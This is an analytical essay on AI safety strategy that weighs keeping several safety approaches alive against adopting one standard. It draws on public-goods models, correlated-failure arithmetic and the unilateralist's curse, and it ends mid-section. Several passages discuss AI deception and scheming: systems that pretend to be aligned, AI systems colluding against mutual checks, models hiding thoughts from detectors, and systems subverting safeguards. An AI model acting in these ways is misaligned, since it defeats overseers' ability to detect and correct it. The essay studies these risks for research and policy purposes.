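# Rival approaches to AI safety: when to keep several alive and when to settle on one standard

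## What has to be decided, and why nobody knows the right answer

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it deals with alignment, which the UK government describes as steering advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, AI companies follow different safety practices, and governments have started to pass laws. Nobody has shown that any of these will still work on much more capable systems. Anyone who funds, uses or mandates such protections therefore has to choose between keeping several going and settling on one.

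The Alignment Project is an example of a funder with a fixed budget. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes its first round, for which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had £27 million from a coalition of states, charities and companies. The institute received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. Among the winners, the non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, want to make training more predictable by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model as it learns.

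These projects differ on what the main problem is. Roughly, LawZero's design makes most sense if the danger lies in systems with aims of their own, the economists' work if the right rules can govern an AI system's behaviour, and the Stanford project if the main difficulty is that nobody can tell what training will produce. The fund's call for proposals, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, reflects the same split in its two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Someone who thinks the second question hopeless in the time available should put everything into the first, while someone who expects a capable enough system to get round any barrier should put everything into the second.

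There may also be no second chance to rebalance. The UK AI Security Institute says on the current page for its fund, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

The wider field is no more united. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey by the research group Arb Research, lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Some agendas rest on assumptions that contradict each other. "Iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs after its initial training, assumes among much else that models will find deception hard. Work on AI control starts from the opposite supposition, that early transformative systems are already trying to subvert their safeguards, and looks for ways to get useful work out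 of them anyway. (The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so their counts are a rough map.)

### Three places where everyone can make the same bet

An approach is an alignment method, a laboratory safety practice or a legal rule meant to make AI safe. A monoculture is when nearly everyone relies on the same approach, or on approaches that fail under the same conditions. For example, a company could run three monitoring tools from three suppliers, all of which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If that reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, all three tools fail.

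Monocultures can arise at three levels, and different people decide at each.

The first is research agendas, which are decided by funders, research managers and, to a surprising degree, the researchers themselves. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." A monoculture can form at this level without anyone planning it, because people drift towards work that is publishable, well paid or close to the product. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment "in some sense", mostly in the teams that finish models at the big companies.

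The second is laboratory practice, which covers the tests a company runs before release, what it monitors afterwards and what result would make it stop. These decisions are made by the safety leads, executives and boards of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these companies publish safety frameworks, their own rules for assessing severe risks and responding when they rise.

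The third level is law, where legislators write the rules and regulators such as the European Commission interpret and enforce them. A choice at this level affects the other two. If a statute requires one particular test, every laboratory will run that test and much research money will go into improving it.

### Why nobody can just work out the odds

Choosing among approaches would be fairly routine if people knew the odds. An insurer with a hundred thousand houses to cover knows roughly how many will burn, even though it can't tell which ones. For each option, it can multiply the value of every outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the largest total. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this "risk" and used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can put a number on the chances.

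The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, calls uncertainty deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. As i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* explains, people in this position can still list the plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance.

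A simple example shows where the usual arithmetic fails. Suppose a funder must give its whole budget either to agenda A, which works only if future AI systems resemble today's, or to agenda B, which works only if they do not, and success is worth the same either way. A is the better choice if the probability of resemblance, *p*, is above 0.5. One adviser puts *p* at 0.9 and another at 0.2. Their average is 0.55, which favours A, though neither adviser believes that figure. Adding a third adviser who says 0.3 lowers the average to 0.47, which favours B. A fourth may say that both agendas rest on a wrong description of the problem, in which case no value of *p* helps.

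For such cases, RAND advises looking for policies that do acceptably across many futures and designing them so that people can adjust them later. Robert Lempert, who works on these methods at RAND, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that under these conditions prediction-based methods can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions, which is a reason not to start from forecasts. The drawback of RAND's advice is that a policy that is tolerable in every future will usually look second-best in the one that occurs.

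AI experts seem to disagree about how to model the problem, not just about the probabilities within a shared model. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. On the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AI that outdoes the best human scientists, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40.

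There are two reasons for caution with these numbers. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Some of the disagreement may also come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Among respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading could resolve that part of the disagreement. It would probably do little to resolve the disagreement between Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero, because both already know the arguments.

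A poll of experts can help a funder spot candidates, but it cannot settle which camp has the problem right. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ran one, reported in *Expert Survey*, because they saw uncertainty about which research reduces most risk per dollar as a bottleneck. They asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas on importance and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring clear progress, then multiplied the two averages. Research into how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a perfect 5.00 for importance, but only three people gave that rating. O'Brien and colleagues had recruited mainly by inviting people who had written the papers they used as examples of each area, and asked respondents to rate only what they knew. The ranking therefore largely reflects what specialists think of their own specialities, so it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53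 found at least one direction both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call the results directional.

### What makes AI safety a hard case

Plenty of fields live with disagreement and sort it out by trying things. AI safety has more trouble doing so, for three reasons.

Feedback on a safety method comes late, because the method can look fine for years while the systems it governs are too weak to defeat it. A lack of failures during that time is weak evidence that the method works. People may also be measuring the wrong things. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a persistent gap between how people usually measure AI progress and the capabilities that matter most for policy and national security.

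Methods that work on today's models may also fail on future ones, which the UK AI Security Institute gives as a reason for its fund's existence. Nobody knows how soon those models will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, reviews the evidence with contributions from more than a hundred experts. In its summary of the report, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

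Some failures cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. The Federation of American Scientists is concerned about a worse case, in which systems pursue misaligned objectives in ways that people find hard to detect or interrupt.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a partial answer to the first two points. It defends "iterative deployment", the gradual release of more capable systems while strengthening safeguards, so that problems surface early and give concrete evidence of what works. How far this helps depends on whether early, small failures resemble the later, large ones. If they do, experience will turn much of the deep uncertainty into ordinary risk, but if they don't, it will mostly produce unwarranted confidence. OpenAI appears unwilling to rely entirely on the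 resemblance, since the same announcement commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, partly for research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

Waiting for better evidence is also a choice. Policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for enough evidence and intervene too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma, according to the law firm Wiggin.

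### An early case for spreading the bets

The argument for variety predates today's chatbots. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) went through the assumptions behind safety research and argued that, because research on future systems is inherently speculative, different teams should work under different assumptions so that at least some of those assumptions turn out to be right.

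One question is how closely future systems will resemble current ones. If they also learn by reinforcement (trial, error and reward), people can expect them to game their rewards in cleverer ways, and experiments on current systems are very useful. If they don't, theory deserves more of the effort. Another question is how abstractly to approach a problem. For human values, the options range from writing down explicit ethical constraints to specifying a process by which a system would work the values out. A third is whether to define a concept directly or let the system learn it from data. Krakovna wanted to do both, because a direct definition is unlikely to work alone but can show what the system should aim to learn. The last question concerns modularity. If a system is made of separately trained parts, designers can limit each part and use some parts to check others, but few people were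 studying such systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group doing theoretical work on idealised agents, was controversial even within the field. Krakovna argued that its work was still quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. On this view, an agenda can be worth pursuing without being the most likely to succeed, as long as it covers a reasonable possibility that the others leave open.

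The rule's weak point is the word "reasonable", for which Krakovna offered no test. Without one, following the rule would mean funding any eccentric whose ideas nobody else shared. Krakovna also didn't specify how much money such an agenda should get, and parts of the post are now dated. Its example of current progress is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and its reasoning has held up better than its list of neglected assumptions, which describes the field in 2017.

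The question here is how much variety to keep among the ways of making AI safe. This is different from variety among the AI systems in use, which matters because many users may depend on a single model, as when every bank screens loans with the same system and rejects the same people. It is also different from diversity among researchers, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for variety in methods, since a team drawn from five continents can all work on one method. Diversity among researchers can still be relevant. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* and called for a more pluralistic conception of the field, partly because a narrow focus on existential risk may put off researchers who come to safety from other angles. Those researchers may bring new assumptions, which are what matter for this question.

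### The excuse problem

A developer can use the case for variety as an excuse to avoid an expensive precaution. It can say that nobody knows what works, that its own practice is one of many worth trying, and that a common rule would lock the whole field into a guess. All three claims may be true, and the excuse becomes more convincing as uncertainty grows. But together they let the developer choose its own test, judge whether it has passed, and carry on, while the people a failure would harm have no say.

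This has some support in practice. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's briefing on the report of that name, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards, so the other 97% can hardly be counted as rival approaches to safety. BISI also notes that existing safety frameworks are voluntary, which raises doubts about whether regulation is adequate. Even Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published Krakovna's post, argued in February 2026 that people's safety should not depend on what a company decides for itself, and called on lawmakers to set firm legal limits.

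Krakovna and Tegmark can both be right, since Krakovna was writing about research and Tegmark about the conduct of companies. Someone can also be unsure which of five fire-escape designs is best and still be quite sure that a building needs an exit. That points towards a common minimum, a set of requirements that everyone must meet, with approaches free to differ beyond it. But a minimum is itself a uniform rule, so if the people who write it make a mistake, the mistake affects everyone.

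So neither "let many approaches compete" nor "agree on a standard" will do as a general policy. Someone facing an actual choice has several things to settle, and the order matters because each answer changes the next question:

1. Does the best effort decide the outcome, or the weakest? One successful research team can help everyone. One careless laboratory can hurt everyone.
2. Would the alternatives fail together? If so, paying for several buys little protection.
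3. How much money, and how many people, should each approach get?
4. How long should testing go on before the cost of keeping options open exceeds what anyone is likely to learn?
5. When should people drop an approach or settle on one, and how do they keep a way back if they have chosen badly?

Funders, laboratories and lawmakers each have to go through these steps themselves. Faced with the same uncertainty, a funder may well support sixty projects while a lawmaker writes one rule.

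## Deciding whether the best effort or the weakest one settles the outcome

Economists have usually assumed that when people contribute to something they all share, everyone gets the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contribution, as when many people try to win one overwhelmingly important prize.

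Say five groups put in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of effort. The weakest-link outcome is 1 and the best-shot outcome is 10. One more unit raises the best-shot outcome only if it goes to the strongest group, and raises the weakest-link outcome only if it goes to the weakest. So where someone should spend a little extra money depends on which rule holds.

Real cases often lie in between. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range. The range also includes "weaker-link" problems, in which the lowest contributions matter more than the rest but don't settle the outcome alone, and "better-shot" problems, in which the same is true of the highest.

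### Finding a method and preventing a disaster

Finding an alignment method that works is mostly a best-shot problem. If one of the 60 teams in the Alignment Project found such a method and published it, everybody could use it, and the failure of the other 59 would cost only money. If each team independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. But if all 60 projects depend on one assumption with a 2% chance of being true, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2%.

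The best effort settles the outcome only if somebody recognises the successful method and the people who build AI adopt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that either will happen. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the field has not shown that it can tell good plans from bad ones, even with years to think and nobody trying to fool it. On adoption, they point to website passwords, where finding a better rule was easier than getting it adopted. The man who wrote the old US guidelines calling for gibberish passwords full of capitals and symbols apologised in 2017, yet banks were still demanding such passwords in 2025.

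Preventing any one developer from releasing a catastrophic system is mostly a weakest-link problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty on superintelligence starts from an extreme version of it, in which catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The problem has the same structure on milder views. If four developers guard a dangerous model perfectly and a fifth publishes the weights of a similar one, the world is only as well protected as the fifth developer's model.

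People are more tempted to leave the work to others in a best-shot problem, where a second success adds little, than in a weakest-link problem, where anyone who slacks lowers the level for everybody, themselves included. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support.

For research, this is an argument for public funding, since each company can hope that a rival will pay for the breakthrough. For releases, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that participants value the shared good and know that their own effort may decide whether they get it. Hirshleifer had in mind disasters in which a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary does not believe that anything like this depends on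 its effort, and Field's survey suggests that AI experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

### Five safeguards, arranged in different ways

Suppose a developer puts five safeguards on one system, and each fails independently with probability 0.1. If harm requires all five to fail, the chance of harm is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Engineers call this layering of safeguards defence in depth.

If five developers each use one of the same five safeguards, each safeguard still has a 0.9 chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59, so the chance of at least one failure is 0.41.

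If all five developers instead use the same safeguard, and it fails for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one failure drops to 0.1.

Whether the developers use five different safeguards or share one, the expected number of failures is 0.5. The difference is in how the failures bunch. With different safeguards they mostly come singly, while with a shared one they come five at a time or not at all. Which is worse depends on how many failures the world can take:

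| Disaster happens if there are | Five different safeguards | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more failures | 41% | 10% |
| 2 or more failures | 8.1% | 10% |
| 3 or more failures | 0.86% | 10% |
| 4 or more failures | 0.046% | 10% |
| 5 failures | 0.001% | 10% |

Using different safeguards helps when disaster requires all of them to fail, and hurts when one failure is enough. With these numbers, five different safeguards are already slightly better than one shared safeguard if the world can survive just one failure, and much better if it can survive more.

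If one failure is enough to settle the outcome, a shared safeguard can be much worse than each of the alternatives and still be the right choice. Its probability of failure could be as high as 0.41 before it did as badly as five different safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. This is a strong argument for a common standard, but it depends on knowing roughly how good the shared safeguard is. Under deep uncertainty, everybody may agree on a safeguard that is certain to fail.

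The figure of one in 100,000 for defence in depth is also far too optimistic. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of combining many techniques, makes the same calculation and then calls its assumptions too rosy, mainly because a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break every safeguard at once. The post counters that the system would not know exactly which defences it faced, but this helps only while people can keep the defences secret from a system that may be very good at discovering them.

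If the five safeguards on one system always fail together, they are no better than one, and the chance of harm goes back up to 0.1. Correlated failure, the tendency of several approaches to fail in the same circumstances, therefore weakens defence in depth, but across developers it lowers the chance that any system fails. Measuring this tendency requires separate tests.

A rule can also hold all developers to the same standard while requiring each system to use a variety of safeguards. If all five developers had to use all five safeguards, the chance of a disaster anywhere would be at most about one in 20,000, again assuming independence. This is the safest arrangement here, but it costs each developer five times as much and even the least willing one has to comply, so it would probably take a minimum standard to achieve.

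### When many people can each decide to go ahead

The formula behind the 41% figure also applies to judgement. Several laboratories might each have to decide whether to publish a model's weights. All of them want what is best for the world, but publication would in fact do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled such situations in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

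In their model, *N* agents each estimate the value of an initiative. Each estimate is the true value, *V*, plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, each agent has some probability *p* of wrongly estimating it as positive, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

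Everyone in the model is unselfish and makes an unbiased estimate, but the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so because he thought a few could do little harm.

AI companies gain commercially from a release, which makes each of them more likely to go ahead and raises the chance that at least one will. But their errors are not independent, because their staff read the same papers and move between the same firms, and this lowers that chance.

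Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Each agent can set a higher threshold, acting only if it estimates the initiative's value to be clearly above zero. If the true values of initiatives are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The group can also vote, which in effect uses the median estimate. Letting an arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, does nearly as well in the model, so most of the benefit comes from having one decision instead of many. As a real example, they cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research and kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

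The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. Under MIRI's draft treaty, training runs above a certain size would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so the more worried country would decide. But the two countries would also have to agree before the treaty body could permanently tighten its thresholds, so the less worried country would decide that. In an emergency, the body's director could change key thresholds alone for up to thirty days. Before writing a veto into a rule, it helps to check whether it favors caution or risk.

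Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection from history, which is that dissidents who ignored their peers seem to have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, and most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so another norm of deference would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better. They add that the curse can be real even if, in the past, it usefully offset too much obedience.

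The best answer is probably one reader's comment under the post, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A vote is only informative if the voters reached their views separately, so people need room to disagree in what they study and say. The post's examples of good mavericks include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. The doctors could have stopped if he had been wrong, whereas a model's weights can't be taken back once they are published.

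### A halt for everyone, or many defences

Two well-known positions on AI policy differ greatly on how dangerous a single failure is, and most of their other disagreements follow from that.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. They think no existing approach would control superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and that combining the approaches would not help. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on their book's website, compares a joint international project to a collaboration of alchemists, who cannot turn lead into gold any better together than alone.

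They argue that training makes a system behave well in situations like those it was trained in, which reveals little about what it will pursue once it is far more capable and has new options. The appetites that led our ancestors to healthy meals on the savannah now lead us to Oreos. On this argument, each safeguard's chance of failure in the example would be close to 1. At 0.95, all five safeguards on one system would fail together 77% of the time even if their failures were independent, and against a superintelligence they probably wouldn't be. That leaves only the number of attempts to reduce.

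Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust a single careful project either. They recall that the operators at Chernobyl and the managers of the Challenger space shuttle each went ahead after three delays, partly because a fourth would have been embarrassing. Two hand-picked disasters are weak evidence about institutions in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that institutions are not their subject. Still, a body that approves research would have to keep saying no for decades to people promising a cure for cancer.

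*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the same website, argues that governments could enforce a halt if they acted soon. As of August 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips running for months. A data centre of that size draws as much power as a small city and is visible from orbit, and a handful of companies make the chips. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. About 30 models had already passed ten times that figure by 2025, so the limit would push training well below its current scale rather than freeze it there. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware, would have to move to a monitored site.

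The limits are so low because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. Limits this low call for harsh enforcement, and as a last resort the treaty would allow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a halt gets harder every month, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed and AI has begun to take over parts of AI research.

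Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control and whose largest effects will take decades. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and find the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. To guard against catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

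They develop the case in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute that deals mainly with misuse. They argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it. Resilience spreads the defences out. People responded to computer worms with better software, faster patches and payments for reporting flaws, and they left the internet open. Tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale have been free for years, and defenders have used them well because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Governments can defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

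In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their most recent statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still want a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part and resilience, which they call the most neglected, is central.

Resilience has its own weakest links, since an unpatched hospital is exposed however secure the bank next door is. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the US government has a poor record at the patient coordination their plan needs. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is spreading through US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports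 in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

The two sides seem to disagree about whether there is anything to control. Yudkowsky and Soares see a bottleneck in chips, while Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and that rivals catch up within months. Both have a point, because chips limit who can train a new leading model, but running or copying an existing one takes far less hardware. The speed at which rivals catch up today is also weak evidence of how fast they would catch up if the treaty bound them too.

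Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on whether people could still respond after the first serious failure. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* makes the optimistic assumption explicit. It describes a long run of recurring AI accidents in which the best-prepared countries do better than the rest, which is possible only if they survive each one. For Narayanan and Kapoor, then, the lower rows of the table apply, and having many different defences is clearly best. Yudkowsky and Soares are in the top row, where one failure is final and society gets no chance to adapt.

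Today's incidents do little to settle this. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", Yudkowsky and Soares took it as proof that developers cannot give an AI the exact aims they want. People also noticed the failure and survived it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Both readings are fair, but the incident doesn't show what would happen with a system that could hide its aims and resist correction.

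The practical recommendations overlap more than the theories do. MIRI wants to use some of the time gained from a halt to make critical infrastructure more resilient, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time. Spending on resilience therefore looks worthwhile on either view. A halt makes sense only to someone who gives real weight to the top row. Someone who is unsure might want strict limits on the few systems that could cause an unrecoverable failure, and resilience against everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody can say in advance which systems those are, and Kapoor and Narayanan would object that the limits would keep getting stricter.

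### Telling which kind of problem it is

A few questions usually separate the cases:

- If one participant succeeds, can the others recognise the success and copy it? If so, the problem is close to best-shot.
- If one participant fails, can the others contain the damage? If they can't, it is close to weakest-link.
- Does harm have to get past every protection, or just one of them?
- How many people could go ahead without anyone else's consent, and could they undo it afterwards?

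The answers can change over time. Once a method works and several teams have confirmed it, the best-shot part of the problem is over. If half the industry still does not use the method, more research grants will not help much.

Misjudging which kind of problem this is produces recognizable signs. A funder who treats a best-shot problem as a weakest-link one will reject proposals because they will probably fail, and will end up with dozens of respectable but similar projects. When a weakest-link problem is treated as a best-shot one, the leading developer's safeguards improve every year and attract wide attention, while near misses keep coming from small firms that nobody was watching. A regulator can also overestimate the harm a single failure would do. If all developers use the same safeguard because one failure would supposedly be fatal, but failures happen and people deal with them, the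 rule adds little protection and exposes everyone to the same flaw.

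## Testing whether the approaches would fail together

The benefit of defence in depth depends on whether the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten techniques that each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

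Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are a hundred million times safer than a single technique that fails 1% of the time if they fail independently, but ten times more dangerous if they always fail together. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it as a protection against misuse, so it matters a good deal which case is closer to the truth.

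### What a small shared cause does to ten layers

Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly in the nuclear industry. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines a common-cause failure as several failures with one shared cause, and warns that it can cancel the benefit of redundancy.

The simplest model splits each layer's failures into two kinds. Say each layer fails with probability *p*. A share *b* of those failures comes from a cause that strikes every layer at once, and the rest are independent. All *n* layers then fail together with a probability of about

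*b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)^*n*

Here *b* × *p* is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and the rest of the formula is the chance that all the layers happen to fail separately at the same moment. With *p* at 0.1, the results are:

| Layers | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
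| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

Suppose ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. But if a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the ten together are no better than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The first three techniques provide nearly all the benefit. Further improvement has to come from making shared failures rarer, and to get close to one in ten billion, the shared cause would have to account for only about one in a billion of each technique's failures.

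The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable six layers and leave four working. A bigger problem is that nobody knows *b* for AI safety. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns, but there are no such records for the AI failures that people worry about most.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai therefore look for shared causes of failure by argument. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family of techniques, and these are less worrying because other techniques can still provide safety. They concentrate on general failure modes, which could affect techniques that look quite different.

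They picked seven techniques as examples of the main current types:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI does some or all of the rating, guided by principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a supervisor less capable than the model provides its training examples, in the hope that the student will outdo the teacher.
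- AI debate: two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- Scientist AI: a system that explains observations and answers questions, with explicit uncertainty, but pursues no goals in the world.
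- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

The seven failure modes are:

- Safety tax: developers cannot or will not bear what the technique costs them in performance, time or money.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: systems learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
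- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine techniques that use one system to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work turns out not to be much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

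In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to that failure mode, and a question mark means they could not tell.

| | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
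| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai filled in the entries from the literature and their own reasoning, and they call the result highly exploratory. Some entries follow directly from how a technique works. For example, RLHF is safe from collusion between AIs because people provide the ratings, but it is less reliable for very capable systems because people cannot rate work they don't understand.

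Other entries are closer to educated guesses. RLAIF gets a "yes" for capability because Dung and Mai know of no case in which it worked when the evaluator was much weaker than the model being rated. It gets a "yes" for emergent misalignment because it resembles RLHF, although nobody has said publicly whether the models in the original experiments had RLAIF training. For debate and capability, the argument is an analogy with gorillas, which could not judge a debate between humans, whatever the format.

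The "no" entries deserve the most suspicion, because a wrong one creates false confidence. Debate gets a "no" for deception because formal results show that honest strategies can win, but only under idealised assumptions. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose system. Representation engineering gets a "no" for capability because it works on the circuits that drive a behaviour, so it "will likely" work on systems of any ability. This is a strong conclusion, since it covers systems that do not exist.

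The table also disagrees with the accompanying text in three places. These disagreements were already in the preprint, Dung and Mai (2025), and they remain in the 2026 conference proceedings:

- The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has "no" for both.
- The text calls capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark.
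- The closing discussion says that representation engineering is prone to deception and nothing else. The table and the detailed analysis both add generalisation.

The table is probably right about representation engineering because, according to the detailed analysis, training a model against a detector of bad thoughts may teach it to hide them. The discrepancy over iterated amplification matters more. Dung and Mai describe it as one of the two most promising techniques, but it looks much less like one if it has the four failure modes given in the text rather than the two in the table.

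### Two combinations

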